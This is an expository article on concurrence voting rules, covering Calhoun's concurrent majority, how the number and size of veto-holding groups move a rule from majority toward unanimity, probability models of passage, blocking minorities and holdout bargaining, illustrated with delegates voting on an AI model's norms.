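# How the number and size of groups push concurrence rules toward unanimity

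## What a concurrence rule is and where it lies between majority and unanimity

A concurrence rule is a voting rule under which a change passes only if each of several groups separately consents to it. Divided societies use such rules to keep a large community from overruling a small one. In Northern Ireland, for example, a measure that goes to a cross-community vote needs a majority among nationalist members of the assembly and another among unionist members. The same idea can govern any shared norms that a bare majority should not be free to rewrite, including those an AI system follows. The rule's effect depends heavily on the number and size of the groups that hold a veto. With one group it is ordinary majority voting, and with very many small groups it comes close to requiring unanimity.

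### The parts of the rule

Suppose that 945 delegates vote yes or no on a change to the norms that a company trains its AI model to follow. The organisers first need a partition, which divides the delegates into groups so that each delegate belongs to exactly one. A delegate who is both a nurse and a parent cannot vote in both groups. The group count, k, is the number of groups whose consent the rule requires. The in-group threshold, q, is the share of a group that must vote yes for the group to consent. Unless stated otherwise, this share is more than one half, so a group of 315 delegates needs at least 158 yes votes to consent.

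If group i has nᵢ members and yᵢ of them vote yes, the change passes when yᵢ > q·nᵢ for every group from 1 to k. It fails if any one group falls short, however large the margin in the others.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

Assemblies used concurrence rules before there was a theory of them. J. Roland Pennock's *Majority Rule* describes medieval assemblies that sought the concurrence of every town or county with a representative present. By his account, this gave way to a plain majority of individual representatives only in the sixteenth century.

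The theory came from John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice president. His *Disquisition on Government*, published after his death in 1850 and reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*, distinguishes two ways of finding out what a community wants. The numerical majority treats the community as one unit and counts individual votes. The concurrent majority consults each interest separately, "through its own majority", and government acts only when all of them agree, so each interest holds a veto over the others. Calhoun thought this veto was necessary because a majority in sole control would use taxes and public offices to enrich itself, and would also interpret any written limits on its own power.

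Calhoun acknowledged the objection that numerous and diverse interests might never agree on anything, but he answered that necessity would force them to compromise. He pointed to the jury, where twelve people must all agree and usually do, and to the old Polish Diet, where any member's veto defeated both the bill under discussion and every other bill of the session. By his count, Poland kept this system for more than two centuries, though he conceded that it made the country easy for its neighbours to manipulate and so led to its fall. Whittington (2021), in *John C. Calhoun, Constitutionalism, and Slavery*, suspects that widespread vetoes are more likely to produce gridlock than consensus.

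For changes to existing norms, Calhoun's answer looks weaker still. He relied on the threat of anarchy to make the interests bargain, since government would stop if they could not agree. When delegates reject a change to a model's norms, the old norms stay in force, so a group that likes them has little reason to bargain. Calhoun did not insist on a veto for every interest. He thought the consent of "a few great and prominent interests" would achieve most of the purpose, because those who had to agree would make up so much of the community that too few people would be left to exploit.

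Calhoun's rule requires unanimity among groups, but people inside a group can still be outvoted. Cafe Hayek's *Was Buchanan’s and Tullock’s Enterprise “Like” Calhoun’s?* (2017) uses this point to separate Calhoun from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, the economists who wrote *The Calculus of Consent*. Buchanan and Tullock wanted individuals to consent unanimously, but only to constitutional rules. They expected people to agree unanimously on easier rules, such as simple majority, for passing ordinary laws. Calhoun wanted every interest to consent to ordinary laws as well.

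Calhoun meant to protect the interests of slaveholders. Whittington describes the concurrent majority as the procedure through which Calhoun hoped to defend slavery, which he called a positive good. In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, Calhoun presented the country as a union of states whose concurrence kept the government legitimate. In practice, this meant a southern veto over any attempt to regulate slavery. Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) asks why he considered white slaveholders a minority in need of protection, but not the people they enslaved.

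Calhoun also changed his mind about the partition. As Whittington recounts, he first treated the states as the groups that needed a veto, then doubted that they matched the real interests, and ended with two groups, the slave states and the free states. The arithmetic of a concurrence rule does not depend on its author's aims. But the rule protects only the groups that its partition recognises, and within each group the majority still decides for everyone. Calhoun avoided this second problem by assuming that all the members of an interest would want the same thing from government.

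### Supermajorities and double majorities

A supermajority rule raises the number of yes votes a change needs, for instance to two thirds, regardless of who casts them. Under a concurrence rule, the result also depends on how the votes are spread across groups. If the 945 delegates are divided into three groups of 315 and a change needs a majority in each, it can pass with 474 yes votes, barely half, as long as each group supplies 158. It fails even with 630 yes votes, exactly two thirds, if they all come from two of the groups.

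Changing the size of the supermajority does not close this gap, and neither does giving some delegates more votes than others. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (2019), a paper on the EU Council, defines the terms needed to show why. In a weighted majority game, each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes when its supporters' weights together reach a threshold. The intersection of several games passes a proposal only if every game passes it. A concurrence rule is therefore an intersection of k weighted games, one per group, each giving weight 1 to that group's members and 0 to everyone else.

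A small example shows that a single weighted game cannot reproduce a concurrence rule. Ann, Bob and Cat form one group, and Dan, Eve and Fay form the other. A proposal needs two votes in each group to pass.

- It passes with the support of Ann, Bob, Dan and Eve. It also passes with the support of Bob, Cat, Eve and Fay.
- Now swap Ann and Fay between those two sets of supporters. Fay, Bob, Dan and Eve have only one vote in the first group, so they fail. Ann, Bob, Cat and Eve have only one vote in the second group, so they fail too.

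Each person appears as many times in the two passing sets as in the two failing sets, so the two pairs have the same total weight under any weights. But if both passing sets reached the threshold and both failing sets fell short of it, the passing pair would have the larger total, so no weights can meet both conditions. The same swap works whenever there are at least two groups with three or more members each.

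A double majority is a closer relative. It requires a majority of all voters and also a majority of the units they belong to, such as states or cantons. Switzerland and Australia both amend their constitutions this way. Since it needs only most of the units, a double majority allows some of them to lose: the 630 yes votes from two groups of 315 pass a double majority and fail a concurrence rule. (The test on units is an m-of-k rule, one that requires the consent of at least m of the k groups.)

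In a double majority, the overall count can block a proposal that wins most of the groups. If 158 delegates vote yes in each of two groups and none do in the third, 316 delegates, about a third of the total, win two groups out of three, and only the overall count stops them. Under a concurrence rule the overall count would be redundant, because if more than half of every group is in favour, more than half of all delegates are.

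### From one group to groups of one

That last observation means that every concurrence rule is at least as strict as simple majority. With one group, the rule is simple majority, and 473 of the 945 delegates can pass a change. With 945 groups of one delegate each, every delegate holds a veto and the rule is unanimity, as in the Polish Diet. A partition into pairs also gives every voter a veto, because more than half of a group of two means both of them.

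A concurrence rule moves from majority toward unanimity through refinement, which creates a new partition only by splitting existing groups. If the voters, their votes and the in-group threshold stay the same, a refinement can never make a change easier to pass.

1. Take any group of n members and split it into subgroups of n₁, n₂, …, nᵣ members, with y₁, y₂, …, yᵣ yes votes.
2. Suppose every subgroup consents. Then y₁ > q·n₁, y₂ > q·n₂, and so on to the last.
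3. Add these inequalities together. The total of yes votes is greater than q·(n₁ + n₂ + … + nᵣ), which is q·n. So the original group consents too.
4. The same holds for every group in the old partition. Any vote that passes after the refinement would also have passed before it.

A group's level of support is a weighted average of the levels in its subgroups, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. If every subgroup reaches the required level, the whole group does too, but the whole group can also reach it when a subgroup does not. For example, if six of nine people vote yes, they consent as one group. If they are split into three groups of three with 3, 3 and 0 yes votes, the last group refuses. Splitting groups in this way, called refinement, therefore removes some winning vote patterns and never adds any.

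This holds only if the threshold stays the same. If the organisers split a group of 315 into three groups of 105 and lower the threshold to more than 40%, 43 yes votes in each group are enough. Those 129 votes would have fallen well short of the original threshold in the undivided group.

Step 3 relies on what voting theorists call reinforcement, the principle that an alternative winning in two disjoint elections should also win when the two electorates vote as one (*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, 2025). Votes on a single yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold always satisfy it, but other methods may not. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet-consistency, the requirement that an option which beats every rival head to head must win (*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, 2024). If the delegates ranked several rival wordings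 of a norm and used a Condorcet method, the groups could share a winning wording and the full assembly could still return a different set of winners, so the refinement result cannot be assumed to hold for that kind of vote.

### When more groups make passage easier

More groups do not always make change harder, because a partition with more groups need not refine the previous one.

Suppose 1,000 people are split into two equal groups, and a change is favoured by 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second. The second group refuses, so the change fails. Suppose the same people are instead split into five groups of 200, each with 100 people from each of the original groups, and the supporters are spread evenly. Every new group then has 90 supporters from the first original group and 30 from the second, for a total of 120, or 60%. All five groups consent and the change passes, even though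 there are more groups and nobody has changed their mind.

This is consistent with the proof because the five groups cut across the old boundary. Had the organisers only split the original two groups, at least one part of the second would have had support of 30% or less and rejected the change. The mixed groups pass it because they disperse its opponents. The 350 people in the second half who voted no had a veto when there were two groups, but they are a minority in each of the five. So we can tell little about how much protection anyone has from the number of groups alone, because it also depends on whether people who disagree with the rest are together in a group of their own.

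### The 945 delegates in equal groups

The number 945 is convenient because it divides into 3, 9, 15, 21 or 45 equal groups of odd size, so no group can tie.

| Group count (k) | Delegates per group | Yes votes for a group to consent | Fewest yes votes that can pass a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 473 | 473 |
| 3 | 315 | 158 | 474 |
| 9 | 105 | 53 | 477 |
| 15 | 63 | 32 | 480 |
| 21 | 45 | 23 | 483 |
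| 45 | 21 | 11 | 495 |
| 945 | 1 | 1 | 945 |

The last column barely changes until the final row. Even with 45 groups, a change can pass with 495 yes votes, or 52.4% of the delegates, if exactly 11 of those votes come from each group. Concurrence rules push toward unanimity because votes are rarely spread so evenly. Measuring this effect requires the probability that each group consents.

Only some of the steps down the table can be refinements. Three groups of 315 can each split into three groups of 105, and those can each split into five groups of 21, so the sequence 3, 9, 45 works. The sequence 3, 15, 45 also works, and the three groups can split directly into 21 groups of 45. But groups of 105 can't be split into groups of 63 without mixing delegates from different groups, and the same problem arises in going from 15 groups to 21 and from 21 to 45. The proof doesn't cover those steps.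 If one group of 105 opposes a change that the other 840 delegates support, the change fails with nine groups. If the same delegates are instead divided into fifteen groups of 63, with seven opponents in each, the change passes 56 to 7 in every group.

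## How to work out the chance that a change passes

The chance that every group consents depends on why the groups disagree. They may differ only by chance in who sits in which group, or they may have lasting differences in outlook. They may also tend to react alike, so that one proposal pleases nearly every group and the next pleases few. Each case has its own formula, but all of them use the group pass probability, which is the chance that a given group consents.

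### Chance alone

Suppose each of the 945 delegates favours a change with probability 0.6, independently of all the others. If a group of n members needs m yes votes to consent, the binomial distribution gives the group pass probability:

P = Σ C(n, y) · 0.6^y · 0.4^(n−y), summed over y from m to n

C(n, y) is the number of ways to pick y yes voters out of n members. For a group of 21, the chances of 11 through 21 yes votes add up to 82.56%. Because the delegates decide independently, the groups do too, so the chance that all k groups consent is P^k. With 45 such groups, that is about 1 in 5,600.

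For groups of odd size n, the same probability is the regularised incomplete beta function with both parameters equal to (n+1)/2 (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026, *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*). Most statistical software has this function built in.

| Groups (k) | Delegates per group | Standard deviation of a group's yes share | Chance that one group consents | Chance that all consent |
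|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 1.6 points | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 315 | 2.8 points | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| 9 | 105 | 4.8 points | 98.10% | 84.2% |
| 15 | 63 | 6.2 points | 94.63% | 43.7% |
| 21 | 45 | 7.3 points | 91.35% | 15.0% |
| 45 | 21 | 10.7 points | 82.56% | 0.02% |

People's opinions are the same in every row, with expected support at 60%. With 45 groups, about eight will refuse on average, but the change passes only if none do.

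Two separate things are going wrong here. More groups mean more chances of a refusal, and smaller groups are each more likely to refuse by accident. To pull the two apart, we have to let the total number of delegates vary:

| | 9 groups | 45 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 105 delegates in each | 84.2% | 42.2% |
| 21 delegates in each | 17.8% | 0.02% |

Having five times as many groups of the same size halves the chance that a change passes. Keeping nine groups but shrinking each to a fifth of its size lowers the chance even more. An organiser who needs many groups can therefore regain much of the lost chance by recruiting more people into each.

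When each member has a 60% chance of voting yes, a larger group is less likely to refuse, because the standard deviation of its yes share is √(0.24/n). The share has to fall ten points below 60% before the group refuses, which is about two standard deviations in a group of 105 but less than one in a group of 21. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the same effect in 1785. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts that he used it to argue that larger bodies are more likely to decide correctly, provided each voter is right more often than wrong. His theorem also applies to consent if each voter is more likely to be in favour than against.

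Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the exact gain in the chance of passing from adding two members to an odd-sized group. The new members can alter the result only if the margin was one vote. Two yes votes pass a change that was losing by one, and two no votes defeat a change that was winning by one. When each member favours the change with probability above one half, the first case is more likely, so adding members raises the chance that the change passes. Going from 21 members to 23 raises it by 1.1 percentage points, while going from 105 to 107 raises it by less than 0.1. If members are more likely to oppose the change than to favour it, the effect reverses, and small groups are more likely to consent by chance. At exactly one half, the size of an odd group makes no difference.

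An even-sized group is less likely to consent than an odd-sized group with one more member, because a tie counts as a refusal. A group of 20 consents with probability 75.5%, seven percentage points lower than a group of 21. When the groups are unequal, P^k is replaced by the product of each group's probability of consenting, which cannot exceed the smallest of those probabilities. If the organisers give 21 delegates a group of their own and put the other 924 together, the change passes 82.6% of the time, compared with 99.95% for three equal groups.

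Even if support is stronger and each delegate favours the change with probability 0.7, all 45 groups consent only 30% of the time, although a single group of 21 consents 97.4% of the time.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that everyone in a group has the same chance of voting yes. *More, better or different* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, uses a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding to show how much this assumption can affect the result. In its example, the members of a three-person jury have an average probability of 0.7. If each has exactly 0.7, they reach a majority 78.4% of the time. If two are certain and the third has a probability of 0.1, the average is still 0.7, but a majority is guaranteed. Similarly, a group with 13 firm supporters and 8 firm opponents never refuses by accident. Whether a change passes then depends on how the firm supporters and opponents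 are distributed among the groups.

### Groups that differ

The chance-alone model also makes the results of large groups far too similar. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that if a million people voted by independent coin flips, the margin between two candidates would have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Real elections of that size are seldom so close. Changing the coin's bias moves the average but still leaves the spread unrealistically small.

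So let support itself vary from group to group. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the groups are large enough for accidents of membership not to matter. A group refuses when its support is at least one standard deviation below the mean, so the group pass probability is 0.84. In general:

P = Φ((mean support − threshold) / standard deviation)

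Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the groups' leanings are independent of one another, all k consent with probability P^k.

| Groups (k) | Standard deviation 5 points | Standard deviation 10 points | Standard deviation 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Under this model, making groups larger helps only partly. In small groups, the variance from chance differences in who the members are roughly adds to the variance from real differences between groups. With real differences of 10 points, a group of 21 consents about 76% of the time, a group of 105 about 82% and a group of 315 about 83%. The figure never rises above 84%, however large the group, because adding members only makes the vote reflect the group's opinion more accurately, and some groups are opposed.

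The standard deviation of 10 points may not hold for a different partition, so it needs to be checked. Suppose organisers merge ten such groups into five by joining them in pairs. If the two groups in each pair leaned independently, merging would average out their leanings, the standard deviation would fall to 7.1 points, and the chance of passage would rise from 18% to 66%. If they already thought alike, the standard deviation would stay at 10 points and the chance would rise only to 42%.

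Election data suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) compares the winning margin with the number of voters in every US state for the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If voters were independent, the margin would shrink with the square root of the electorate, a power of −0.5. The best-fitting power was −0.16, and the relation was similarly weak in US legislative elections and European national elections. If the spread between merged groups followed the −0.16 rule, the five groups would pass the change about 49% of the time. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi attribute the weak relation to swings of opinion across localities, regions and the whole country. Such swings also undermine the assumption that one group's consent is independent of another's.

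### Groups that move together

When some proposals please almost everyone and others divide almost every group, one group's consent is evidence that the next will consent too. Multiplying the groups' separate probabilities then underestimates the chance that the change passes.

*Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) builds this into a formal model. Each group has a bias on each proposal, from −1 (total rejection) to +1 (total support), and a member of a group with bias t votes yes with probability (1 + t)/2. In the simplest version, each group's bias is drawn independently, so the probability of any overall result is a product with one factor per group, as in the earlier calculations. In the fuller version, the bias is the sum of a global part, which all the groups share, and a local part. Because the global part links the groups,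 one has to calculate the probability for each value of it and then take the average, instead of using a single product.

Kirsch and Toth assume that yes and no are equally likely across all proposals, since any question can be phrased the other way round. This assumption suits the design of a council but suits changes to existing norms less well, because people draft such changes hoping they will pass.

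A simple way to do the averaging is to let the group pass probability itself vary from proposal to proposal. Call it θ, assume every group has the same θ on a given proposal, and give it a Beta(4,1) distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 4θ³ and a mean of 0.8. Given θ, all k groups consent with probability θ^k. Averaging over proposals gives:

P(all consent) = ∫ θ^k · 4θ³ dθ = 4/(4 + k)

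We can also work out the result step by step. The first group consents with probability 4/5. If it does, the second consents with probability 5/6. If both do, the third consents with probability 6/7, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After ten consents, the eleventh group consents with probability 14/15, whereas under independence the probability would still be 4/5.

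This is the beta-binomial model, with groups in place of voters. Ladha's *Condorcet's jury theorem in light of de Finetti's theorem* (1993) is a primary source for its logic. As Kaniovski describes it, jurors who share information can vote independently given that information and still have positively correlated votes overall. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) applies the beta-binomial to voters who influence one another. It also shows that independence is a special case, reached as both beta parameters grow large in a fixed ratio and the variance of the beta distribution shrinks to zero.

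The correlation between any two groups' consents is 1/(α + β + 1), where α and β are the beta parameters. For Beta(4,1) it is 1/6. In the next table, the mean stays at 0.8 and only the correlation changes.

| Groups (k) | Independent | Correlation 1/6 | Correlation 1/2 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
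| 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 0.00004 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 1/6 has a negligible effect on the chance of passage with two groups, but nearly triples it with ten. The gain comes from popular proposals. Under Beta(4,1), about a third of proposals have a θ above 0.9, and they make up 77% of the changes that pass all ten groups. So the correlation does little to help a contentious change pass. The rule blocks contentious changes while letting through many that nearly everybody likes.

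In the last column the number of groups has no effect, because one group's answer determines all the others. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, show how a population can come close to this. In their model of a union of states, one common belief, which changes from proposal to proposal, influences every voter. When the states are large, each state's majority almost always follows the common belief, so practically all the states vote the same way. Small groups would not, because in a group of 21, chance in who the members are can still produce a majority against a 60% lean.

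Real populations lie between these extremes, with some variation shared and some local. For their simulation of the 2000 US presidential election, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx estimated how much the vote moves between elections at each level. The standard deviations were 6 points for the nation, 2 for the region, 4 for the state and 9 for the congressional district. When these are squared to give variances, the national swing accounts for about a quarter of the variance in a district's result, and nearly two thirds in a state large enough for differences among its districts to average out. Large groups may therefore be more correlated with one another than small ones, which is another reason a few large groups are easier to satisfy.

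Suppose again that groups' support averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, but that half of the variance comes from a shared swing. The chance that one group consents stays at 0.84, but the chance that all consent rises from 0.42 to 0.59 for five groups and from 0.18 to 0.46 for ten. The correlation between the groups' levels of support is 0.5, but the correlation between their consents is only about 0.28, because a yes or no discards most of the information in a percentage. Anyone who uses a correlation in these formulas needs to know whether it is between levels of support or between consents.

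Even the right correlation doesn't settle the answer. Kaniovski stresses that individual probabilities and pairwise correlations usually leave many joint distributions possible once there are three or more voters. The same holds for groups, and the differences can be large. Here are three populations in which each group consents with probability 0.8 and each pair has a correlation of 1/6:

- In the first, θ follows Beta(4,1), and ten groups all consent 29% of the time.
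- In the second, every group is certain to accept 40% of proposals, and on the rest each consents independently with probability 2/3. Ten groups all consent 41% of the time.
- In the third, every group is certain to reject 4% of proposals, and on the rest each consents independently with probability 5/6. Ten groups all consent 16% of the time.

Kaniovski discusses a method from the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur that makes the answer unique by setting all correlations among three or more voters to zero. It works poorly when there are many groups because, as Kaniovski and Zaigraev note, it allows a common correlation of at most 2/(n − 1) among n voters. For 45 groups, that limit is about 0.045. The beta model has no such limit, but it can represent only positive correlation.

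Negative correlation arises when one group's gain is another's loss. If two groups each consent to 80% of proposals but never refuse the same one, both consent to only 60%, compared with 64% if their decisions were independent. Five such groups could each refuse a different 20% of proposals, so that none passes. Without knowing how the groups' decisions are correlated, we can say only that the five would jointly pass between 0% and 80% of proposals.

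### Which model fits a real population

The calculation requires the size of each group and its number of yes votes on each of a fair number of past proposals. Individual voting records that identify each person's group are better still. A single referendum shows how far the groups differ, but seeing whether their support rises and falls together requires comparing several proposals.

The first step is to measure how much support for one proposal varies between groups. If overall support is p, chance alone predicts a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) for groups of n. *Une étude de physique sur les élections* (2009), a French thesis, shows how to test this prediction. It sorts communes by the number of votes cast, plots the standard deviation of their results and compares it with the binomial prediction. A spread well above that prediction rules out the chance-alone model. The test is much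 weaker with small groups. Real differences of 10 points would raise the spread among groups of 105 from about 5 points to about 11, which is hard to miss, but among groups of 21 they would raise it only from 10.7 points to about 14.5.

With more detailed records, organisers can test whether the makeup of the groups matters by shuffling their members. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi took the presidential vote in the 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing from each election and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states of the original sizes. The exponent, which had been −0.16 for real states, became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 of the square-root rule. The national swing and which voters lived in the same state had therefore kept large states from being close. Organisers can similarly reassign delegates to groups at random many times and recalculate the result each time.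 If the real groups refuse no more often than the shuffled ones, chance alone is an adequate model.

One can test whether groups tend to consent to the same proposals by comparing how often all of them consented with the product of their separate consent rates. The test needs far fewer past proposals when there are many groups. With ten groups, about 26 proposals can distinguish the Beta(4,1) rate of 0.29 from the independent rate of 0.11 at two standard errors. With two groups, distinguishing 0.67 from 0.64 would take about 1,250. When the record is short, the correlation between the groups' percentages of support is more informative than a count of joint consents.

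There are also estimators for this kind of data based on the Curie–Weiss model, which physicists devised for magnets. The model assumes that voters tend to agree with one another, and a single number sets the strength of that tendency. At zero they vote independently, and as the number grows they approach unanimity. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) estimates the number for each group from its votes, and *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025) does so when only some of the members' votes are visible. Other models of dependence use different parameters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates one of these models, in which an opinion leader sways the voters, into covariances and correlations, so that results from one model can be applied to another.

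All of these methods assume that future proposals will resemble past ones, but a concurrence rule may change what gets proposed. If drafters used to bring forward anything a bare majority might accept, and now drop whatever one group is sure to refuse, the proposals that reach a vote will be more popular than past ones. If the easy changes come first, later proposals can be less popular. For a new body with no record, it is safer to calculate the chance under several correlations than to rely on one. For ten groups that each consent 80% of the time, the chance rises from 11% to 54% as the correlation rises from zero to one half.

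## How to find the smallest minority that can block a change

Before anyone votes, the organisers of a new body can calculate the smallest number of people who could block a change, because it depends only on the rule and the sizes of the groups. The chance that a change passes is harder to estimate because it also depends on how opinions vary, which the organisers can only guess.

### Half of the smallest group

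A blocking minority is a set of people who can defeat a change by opposing it, whatever everyone else does. To find the smallest one, we suppose that everyone favours the change except a few opponents, and look for where the fewest opponents could defeat it.

1. A group of n members consents only if more than q·n of them vote yes. It therefore refuses once (1 − q)·n of them vote no.
2. One refusal defeats the change. Opponents in any other group add nothing, so the cheapest way to block is to have them all in one group.
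3. The number (1 − q)·n is lowest in the group with the fewest members.

If the smallest group makes up a share s of the population, the blocking share is (1 − q)·s. With simple majorities, this is half of s, so if there are k equal groups, each with a share of 1/k, the blocking share is 1/(2k).

| Equal groups (k) | Blocking share, threshold 1/2 | Blocking share, threshold 2/3 | Blocking share, threshold 3/4 |
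|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Raising the threshold inside each group from one half to three quarters lowers the blocking share by the same amount as doubling the number of groups.

Small groups need rounding because a blocking minority must be a whole number of people. The exact count is n minus the rounded-down value of q·n. Of the 945 delegates, 53 (5.6%) can block a change when there are nine groups of 105, and 11 (1.2%) can block it when there are 45 groups of 21. With groups of one, the formula 1/(2k) gives half a person, but blocking takes one person.

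### Why a 90% guarantee is not a 90% supermajority

With k equal groups, if fewer than 1/(2k) of the population oppose a change, no group can contain enough opponents to reject it. Overall support above 1 − 1/(2k) therefore guarantees passage. That threshold is 75% for two groups, 90% for five and 95% for ten.

A rule with five groups treats most votes differently from a 90% supermajority, even though 100 people out of 1,000 can block a change under either rule. If a change needs more than 90% of the 1,000, any 100 people can block it. With five groups of 200, 100 opponents can block it only if they are all in the same group. If they are scattered at random, about 20 land in each group, and the change passes in every group by roughly 180 to 20.

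As with the 945 delegates, a change can pass on little more than half the votes, in this case 505, if they are spread evenly across the groups. Every change that clears the 90% supermajority also passes with five groups, but a change with 505 to 900 yes votes can pass or fail depending on how those votes are spread.

The blocking share is thus the best case for a minority, available only when its members are concentrated in one group.

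### Unequal groups

Suppose three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. Blocking a change takes 30% of the population if the opponents are all in the largest group, 15% if they are in the middle one and 5% if they are in the smallest. The smallest minority that can block a change is therefore 5% of the population, the same as with ten equal groups.

For any given number of groups, blocking is hardest when the groups are equal in size, because the smallest of k groups cannot hold more than 1/k of the population. With three equal groups, blocking would have required 16.7% of the population. Splitting a large group may not change the blocking share at all. If the 60% group splits into two groups of 30%, there are four vetoes and the change is less likely to pass, but the smallest blocking minority is still 5%. Because the groups are unequal, an opponent in the 10% group also counts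 six times as much toward the group's refusal as one in the 60% group. Voting-power indices measure this difference more carefully.

Under the Articles of Confederation, which bound the American states together before the Constitution, an amendment needed the consent of every state, though the states differed greatly in population. James Madison, in the essay excerpted in The Great Thinkers' *Federalist No. 40*, recalled a measure that twelve states with fifty-nine sixtieths of the people had approved, but that met the "inflexible opposition" of a majority of the remaining sixtieth. That majority is just over 1/120 of the population, or 0.8%. If the thirteen states had been equal in size, the blocking share would have been 3.8%. It would take sixty equal states to bring that share down to 0.8%.

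### Abstentions

All these figures assume that everyone votes. The threshold applies to all of a group's members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If a share a of the group abstains, the opponents need only 1 − q − a of the group to vote no. If the organisers count only the votes cast, the opponents need (1 − q)(1 − a) of the group.

The difference grows quickly. Here the smallest group has 10% of the population and decides by simple majority:

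| Share of the group abstaining | Active opponents needed if abstentions count as opposition | Active opponents needed if only votes cast count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% of the population | 5% of the population |
| 20% | 3% | 4% |
| 40% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | none | 2.5% |

In the last row, a change that nobody opposes fails because half of one small group didn't vote. Alexander Hamilton described something similar in *The Federalist 22* (1787), where he complained that the absence of a few states had often left the Congress of the Confederation as easy to paralyse as the Polish Diet.

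Abstentions count differently at different stages of amending the US Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of those present and voting in Congress, according to EBSCO. But the next stage requires approval by three quarters of the states, according to the National Constitution Center's *Scholar Exchange*. A state that never takes up the amendment therefore has the same effect as one that rejects it.

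If only votes cast count and 90% of a group abstains, just over 5% of its members can consent for everyone else. Organisers who choose this method may want to set a minimum turnout, but opponents can then sometimes block a change by staying away.

### The thirteen smallest states

Three quarters of fifty states is 37.5, so an amendment needs 38 to ratify it. Under an m-of-k rule like this one, k − m + 1 groups can block a change, in this case 13. If only 12 states refuse, the other 38 are still enough. The smallest blocking population is the combined population of the thirteen smallest states. In the Census Bureau's latest estimates, for July 2025, these are Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Rhode Island, Montana, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia and Nebraska.

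Together they have 15.1 million residents, or 4.4% of the 341.1 million people in the fifty states. If a bare majority in each state can make it refuse, the blocking minority is half of that, about 7.5 million people, or 2.2% of the fifty-state population.

Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia arrived at a slightly lower figure. In a transcript published by the campaign group Wolf-PAC, he takes "a bare majority in the smallest states" and gets less than 2%. The National Constitution Center's *How Difficult Should the Constitution Be to Amend* notes that some people have questioned his calculation. He may have counted only adults as opponents but included children in the total, which would bring the figure below 2%.

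The number assumes that each state follows the majority of its residents, but state legislatures normally decide on amendments. Opponents can control a legislature with about a quarter of the state's voters if they win bare majorities in just over half of its districts, which would halve the figure again, to 1.1%. However, Vermont and Wyoming rarely agree, so the thirteen smallest states are unlikely to form a coalition. A real one would probably include larger states, which would raise the figure.

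Suber (1987), in *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, made the same calculation for earlier censuses, counting all the residents of the refusing states. He found that the blocking share fell from 13.3% in 1790 to 4.3% in 1980, although the three-quarters requirement stayed the same, as small states joined the Union and people became more concentrated in a few large ones. Organisers can therefore expect a blocking share to change as groups grow and shrink.

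Suber also points out that a majority can be unable to block an amendment. In 2025 the twelve largest states held 59.6% of the population, but if they all refused one, the other 38 could still ratify it. Opponents need majorities in thirteen states, so they can fail if they are concentrated in fewer. Under a concurrence rule, one group's refusal is always enough. If the Constitution required the consent of all fifty states, half of Wyoming, about 294,000 people or 0.09% of the US population, could block an amendment.

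### Holdout bargaining

A group whose consent is required can benefit from its veto without using it, by threatening to refuse unless it gets something in return.

Suppose a change would give 90 people 10 points each and take 20 points from each of the ten members of a small group. The 90 would gain 900 points in total, and the ten would lose 200. Under simple majority, the change passes and the ten bear the loss. If their group has a veto, the 90 have to offer them a concession. Both sides end up better off than before if the concession gives the ten more than 200 points and takes less than 900 from the 90, so they bargain within that range.

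In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that each party conceals what it really wants in order to secure as much of the gain as possible. The ten people have a strong incentive to claim that the change would cost them 800, and the others cannot easily check.

More vetoes make this worse. If four small groups each hold out for 300 of the 900, their demands add up to 1,200, and no agreement can satisfy them all. The change then fails even though everyone could have gained from it.

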